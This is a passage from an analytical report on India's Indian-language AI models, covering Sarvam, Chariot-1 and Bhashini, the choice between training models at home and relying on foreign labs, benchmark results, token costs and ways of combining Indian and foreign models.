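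Kumar said Token Factory runs on privately acquired GPUs and that Sarvam had used the IndiaAI subsidy to train its own model. The government also denied any misuse of its support, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

Like Bhashini's move to Yotta, the service gives India more control over hosting but not over how the models are trained. Sarvam may find it more profitable to host foreign models than to keep training its own, which is a commercial risk for the IndiaAI Mission.

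### Chariot-1

The newest models from the IndiaAI Mission are the Chariot-1 language and speech synthesis models, which the IT ministry launched on 26 November 2026. Their developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, was among the first four teams that the government selected, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That name was not among the original four, so one of those startups has probably renamed itself.

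Chariot uses a shared alphabet for Indian scripts. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* that most Indian languages have similar sets of consonants and vowels but write them with different characters. An ordinary model treats the Hindi and Bengali letters for "ka" as unrelated symbols. Chariot's method, IndicShift, represents 1,012 characters from 12 scripts with 350 shared letters, so that what the model learns in one language can help it in another.

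The method also uses up to 60% fewer tokens for Indian-language text than OpenAI's system, which makes a model cheaper to run and lets it take in longer documents. Chariot reported a 5–8% improvement in Indian languages for the same amount of computing, with no loss in English or code. Because IndicShift is open source, BharatGen and Sarvam could test it on their own models. The speech model covers English and 10 Indian languages, so it would not yet replace Bhashini, which covers more.

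### Two ways to answer a spoken question

If a caller asked in Tamil how to replace a lost ration card, a Bhashini-style chain would recognise the speech, translate it into English, find an answer, translate the answer into Tamil and read it aloud.

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, and failures at different steps are independent, all five succeed in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of calls. For 95% of calls to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

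A multilingual text model can read a question and answer it in Tamil, without translating the question into English and the answer back into Tamil. If the two translations and the English answer are each correct 95% of the time, all three steps succeed about 86% of the time. A multilingual model that answers 95% of questions correctly in English may do worse in Tamil because it has seen less Tamil text. It is better than the three-step process only if it answers more than about 86% of Tamil questions correctly.

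A speech-to-speech model could replace all five steps, and Gnani.ai is developing one with IndiaAI support. It would need to succeed in more than 77% of calls to outperform the five-step chain.

These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the steps fail independently. A bad phone line or an unfamiliar dialect can make several steps fail in the same call, and when failures overlap, fewer calls fail in total. With each step succeeding 95% of the time, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 75%, if no two steps ever fail in the same call, to 95%, if all the steps always fail together.

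The calculation also assumes that mistakes cannot be corrected, but a language model can often work out a misheard word from the rest of the sentence, and a caller can repeat the question.

Translation can lose information even without an obvious error. The English sentence "I went to a movie yesterday with my friend" does not give anyone's gender, but a Hindi translation has to, as Madva and colleagues show. A Hindi speaker's original words may make gender clear, but translation through English can lose it and then produce the wrong gender when translating back into Hindi.

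Both designs can handle everyday speech poorly. Madva and colleagues note that language models learn mostly from formal writing, which differs from how people talk. Even common words vary by region. "Money" is *duddu* in Bengaluru Kannada and *rokka* in Dharwad Kannada.

The chain has practical advantages that the percentages don't measure. Engineers can check the text after each step to find a mistake, and they can replace one model without retraining the others. They can also use the best available English model for the answer. A single model may reply faster, but its errors are harder to trace.

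A public service could combine the two designs. It might use a multilingual model for Tamil, which has a lot of digitised text, and keep the translation chain for Bodo or Santali until a single model performs better in those languages.

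## Building Indian-language models at home or relying on foreign labs

A government department that wants an AI service in Hindi or Santali has three main options. It can use a model trained in India, pay a foreign lab for access to one of its models, or run a foreign open model on computers in India.

The government's advisers differ on how much India should spend on training models. In March 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser published a white paper, *Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models* (Lokmat Times, *Govt releases white paper on building indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026). The paper, by Jain and Thakur, calls Indian foundation models "a strategic priority", but it is not formal policy. The finance ministry's economists are more cautious. In *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the 2025-26 Economic Survey, they say India should mostly build small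 models and applications.

### Arguments for training models in India

The IT ministry's main argument when Bhashini moved to Yotta was control of citizens' data. Someone asking about a pension or an illness may reveal private details, and if the answer comes through a foreign lab's API, the lab receives those details. The finance ministry's economists add that models running on local machines suit sensitive work in health care, defence and public administration. These arguments support hosting models in India but don't require training them there, since a department that runs Google's open Gemma model on its own servers sends no data to Google.

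The economists also worry that India could lose access to foreign models. Governments already use critical minerals and semiconductors as bargaining tools, and the economists expect them to use AI the same way. Downloaded open models weaken this argument too, but only while their foreign makers keep releasing new versions. Training models at home gives India some insurance in case those releases stop, although India would still need imported chips.

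Jain and Thakur's central argument is that foreign models under-represent Indian languages and culture, and that biases in a foundation model spread to every service built on it. Madva and colleagues similarly argue that most large models learn about India from translated English text, collected mainly in cities, and so understate the differences between communities.

Foreign labs have a commercial reason to fix part of this problem. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025). That incentive is weaker for small languages. IndQA, the company's test of Indian cultural knowledge, covers ten of the 22 scheduled languages, along with English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. It omits the other 12, including Bodo and Santali. Public money is easiest to justify for languages like these, which have too few paying customers to attract a foreign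 lab.

The last argument is about skills. The economists say that building large models takes "underground knowledge", which people learn by doing and rarely write down. Sarvam's progress supports this. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) lists a score of 8 for Sarvam-M on a general index of model ability, and 18 for the 105-billion-parameter model that Sarvam released ten months later. A sceptic could reply that engineers can learn much of this by adapting foreign models, as Sarvam did with Sarvam-M, and that they may take their skills abroad. The skills argument justifies a few serious training projects, but it doesn't show that India needs 20.

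### Arguments for relying on foreign labs

Foreign labs' best models are more capable. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* compares the company's larger model with four foreign models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Sarvam's model did best at finding information on the web, scoring 49.5 against 28.3 for o4-mini, the runner-up. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, it scored 45.0, well behind o4-mini (68.1) and Claude (66.6). Foreign labs have since released much stronger models, so beating a 2025 model doesn't show that Sarvam's is ahead of the current ones. Sarvam says the newest foreign models were built with far larger computing clusters and budgets.

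How much this gap matters depends on the task. A service that explains how to replace a ration card mainly needs the current rules, which the department can supply along with the question. It doesn't need a model that can do advanced mathematics. A more capable model would make a bigger difference in medical advice, software or scientific research.

The economists' main objection is that trying to catch up with the frontier would be prohibitively expensive. They also argue that data centres would compete with households and industry for power and water. In their simulation of ten years of data-centre growth in India, a shortage of GPUs became the main constraint, even when companies could borrow easily. They call this a stress test rather than a forecast. So far the IndiaAI Mission has had the opposite problem, with officials complaining that too few people use its GPUs.

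The cost argument is much stronger against trying to build frontier models than against building models of Sarvam's size. Sarvam's project costs only 2.4% of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay. BharatGen's plan for models with up to a trillion parameters is harder to defend on cost.

The economists prefer small models built for particular jobs, which can run on phones or ordinary computers. They cite Bhashini and AI4Bharat as examples of frugal AI, alongside landslide alerts in the Himalayas and portable devices for oral cancer screening. Jain and Thakur also want small models for farming, health and education, but they expect developers to make many of them by adapting larger ones. This approach therefore still requires a larger model, which could be a foreign open one.

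The two positions are closer than they appear. The economists object to making frontier models the centre of India's strategy, but they expect current Indian training projects to produce useful know-how. They also warn that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*.

### Do Indian models do better in Indian languages?

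Sarvam says that its 105-billion-parameter model "significantly outperforms all models we evaluated" in Indian languages. It based this claim on its own test:

1. Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English: 50 for general chat and 20 each for science and technology, mathematics and coding.
2. It translated them into all 22 scheduled languages, in both the native script and the Latin letters that people often use in messages.
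3. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers on fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness and length.

Sarvam's larger model won 90% of these comparisons on average, and its 30-billion-parameter model won 89%. The company doesn't name the losing models in its written description of the test. A 90% win rate doesn't mean that 90% of the answers were correct, because a model can win by being more fluent or using the right script. Since all the prompts were first written in English, the test is weak evidence of local knowledge.

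Nvidia and AI4Bharat ran a broader comparison in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). They tested ten open models, including an October 2026 version of Sarvam's larger model. These are some of the results for Indian languages:

| Test | What it measures | Sarvam 105B | Google's Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiVibe | Usefulness of chat answers | 83.0 | 77.6 | 52.2 |
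| Indic Translation Bench | Translation from English | 81.5 | 58.7 | 33.6 |
| IN22 Conv | Translation of conversation from English | 45.9 | 47.4 | 40.4 |
| Indic IFEval | Following instructions exactly | 82.9 | 85.0 | 61.1 |
| MILU 1.5 | Indian exam questions | 84.4 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| IndicQuest v2 | Facts about India | 51.2 | 61.8 | 66.4 |
| Indic GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 72.5 | 84.4 | 88.2 |

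Sarvam's model is clearly competitive, but the results do not show that Indian models are generally better in Indian languages. It does best at chat and on one of the translation tests, while Gemma and Nemotron do better on knowledge and science. IndiVibe is the benchmark Sarvam uses for its own models, and Sarvam's lead there is much smaller than a 90% win rate might suggest.

Nvidia had an interest in the outcome because it makes Nemotron. Some of the translated questions are also faulty. Native speakers reviewed a fifth of the translations that had passed automatic checks and judged only 73.1% valid. The researchers corrected the errors they found, but the unreviewed translations probably contain many more.

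The weak result on Indian facts is the most surprising, because local knowledge is supposed to be a strength of Indian models. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Sarvam's smaller model, using 3,471 questions about Indian history, law, culture and other subjects drawn from textbooks and exam guides. Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B by 13.5 percentage points in English and by 17.4 to 28.3 points in the nine Indian languages tested. The gap was largest in Hindi, where Gemma answered 66.9% of questions correctly and Sarvam 38.6%.

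The comparison is somewhat uneven because Sarvam 30B uses only 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Gemma uses all 31 billion. Sarvam's model therefore needs far less computation, but it probably loses some knowledge as a result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, scored 86.9% in English, but the researchers had also used it to write the questions, which may have helped it.

One test favours an Indian model on local knowledge. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian culture, while general-purpose open models such as Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 14B scored between 10% and 30%. The reported scores are all multiples of ten, so the test may have used very few questions. The models Sarvam-M outscored were also small or old. Because Sarvam-M is built on a French model, its higher score is better evidence for adapting foreign models in India than for training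 new ones there.

Indian developers may be stronger in speech recognition. Shivam reports in *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI* that Sarvam's Saaras V3 made fewer errors than Gemini and GPT-4o on two sets of Indian speech recordings. Sarvam reported these results itself, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### How the frontier labs perform

The comparisons by Nvidia and AI4Bharat cover only open models, so they leave out the frontier labs' best systems, which do well in widely spoken Indian languages. In Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language* ranking from the first half of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92, and none of the top five models was Indian. The scores show that foreign models can reason well in Hindi, but they are not a direct comparison with Sarvam.

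GPT-5 averaged 75.9 across 14 Indian languages in *IndicIFEval* (2026), a test of whether models follow precise instructions. Its scores were fairly consistent, ranging from 70.6 to 80.4. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 62.6. Performance generally dropped less for commercial models than for open ones between English and Indian languages. The open models struggled most in languages such as Odia and Sanskrit.

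OpenAI's IndQA is a harder test of culture. Its 2,278 questions cover subjects from food to architecture, and 261 Indian experts wrote or reviewed them. The experts also listed what a good answer should include, and a model awards points for each item. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. It reports that its models have improved greatly but still have "substantial room for improvement". Because the questions differ between languages, OpenAI warns against using IndQA to rank languages. IndQA is also a poor way to rank OpenAI against Sarvam, because the selection method may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

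Small languages remain the largest gap in the evidence. Sarvam's test covers all 22 scheduled languages, but its headline result is an average, which could hide poor performance in Bodo or Santali. Indian developers also haven't settled on a common benchmark, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Bhashini could help through its ULCA system, which Jain and Thakur describe as accepting both models and test data from researchers. If the government required the same tests in all 22 languages for every model it funded, departments could compare the models before buying.

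### Tokens and running costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, so the cost of processing a word is the number of tokens in it multiplied by the price per token. A system trained on little Hindi text may split a Hindi word into many tokens, which raises the cost to the user.

Sarvam AI uses token counts to argue for Indian models. Its *Sarvam 1* reports that other multilingual models often need four to eight tokens for a word in an Indian script, compared with about 1.4 for an English word. Sarvam-1, an early model that covers ten Indian languages, needs 1.4 to 2.1 tokens for an Indian-script word.

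Suppose a department wants to process a million words of Hindi, using the least favourable figure for Sarvam, 2.1 tokens a word. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* lists Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model at $0.04 per million input tokens. If that model splits words about as efficiently as Sarvam-1, the cost is:

2.1 million tokens × $0.04 per million = $0.084

A foreign model with the same price per token would cost $0.16 at four tokens a word, or $0.32 at eight. To match Sarvam's cost, it would have to charge about half as much per token in the first case and about a quarter as much in the second.

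These savings are small in absolute terms. Bhashini processes about 15 million inferences a day. If each involved 50 words, which is a guess, the input would cost about $63 a day at Sarvam's number of tokens per word and $240 at eight tokens per word. The difference would be larger at a higher price per token, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. Sarvam's figures for its rivals are old, and newer foreign models may split Indian words into fewer tokens.

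A department that runs a model on its own GPUs pays for computation instead of tokens. Sarvam's larger model uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly a third of the computation of Gemma 4 31B, though it has more parameters in total and takes up more memory. This saving in computation is a better argument for Sarvam than the price of input tokens, if its answers are good enough for the job.

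Nagar and Eaves (2024) point out in *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure* that costs add up when a government offers an AI service to hundreds of millions of people. They recommend using small models where they are adequate. They also note that models that reason at length cost more per question. A model that splits words into tokens efficiently can still be expensive if it writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

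### Combining Indian and foreign models

A department can put Bhashini's translation chain in front of a frontier model, which helps in languages the model handles badly. But the foreign lab still receives the citizen's question in English, so the question isn't private, and the lab can still cut off access.

The chain is less useful in widely spoken languages. All ten models with full MILU results from Nvidia and AI4Bharat did better in English than in Indian languages on average, but the gap was small for the strongest models. Translating only the prompt is also risky. *IndicIFEval* found that models followed instructions less well when prompted in English to reply in an Indian language than when prompted in that language.

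Hosting a foreign open model in India solves the privacy problem and protects against a sudden loss of access. Gemma's results suggest that this need not mean worse answers. Indian developers can also improve the model for local use, as Sarvam did when it built Sarvam-Translate on Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. Sarvam-Translate covers 22 Indian languages and can translate web pages, scientific notation and text that contains code, which often cause problems for general models. For a department that needs a service soon, hosting a foreign open model is probably the best-supported option, although India would still depend on Google for the next version of Gemma.

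Indian and foreign developers can also build models and data together. In September 2026 Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat worked with Nvidia to release models for speech, translation and text recognition, which are also Bhashini's main services. Nvidia and AI4Bharat used the translation model, indic-translate, to help build a collection of 2.83 trillion tokens of text in all 22 scheduled languages.

The researchers built the dataset because there is so little Indian-language text online. A leading open collection of English web text has more than 14 trillion words, over 1,200 times the roughly 11 billion Hindi words in its multilingual counterpart. To produce more text, the researchers translated English documents, using Google's Gemma for 12 widely used languages, indic-translate for eight others, and separate methods for Santali and Manipuri. Adding the translated text to a model's training data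 improved its knowledge and reasoning across the 12 languages they tested.

An Indian model can be most useful for the smaller languages. A foreign model was good enough to translate into Hindi and Tamil, but the researchers used an Indian one for most of the others. Because the collection consists of translated English documents, a model trained on it can learn to write in Dogri or Maithili without learning much about the people who speak them. Teaching it about them still requires someone in India to record and transcribe what they say.
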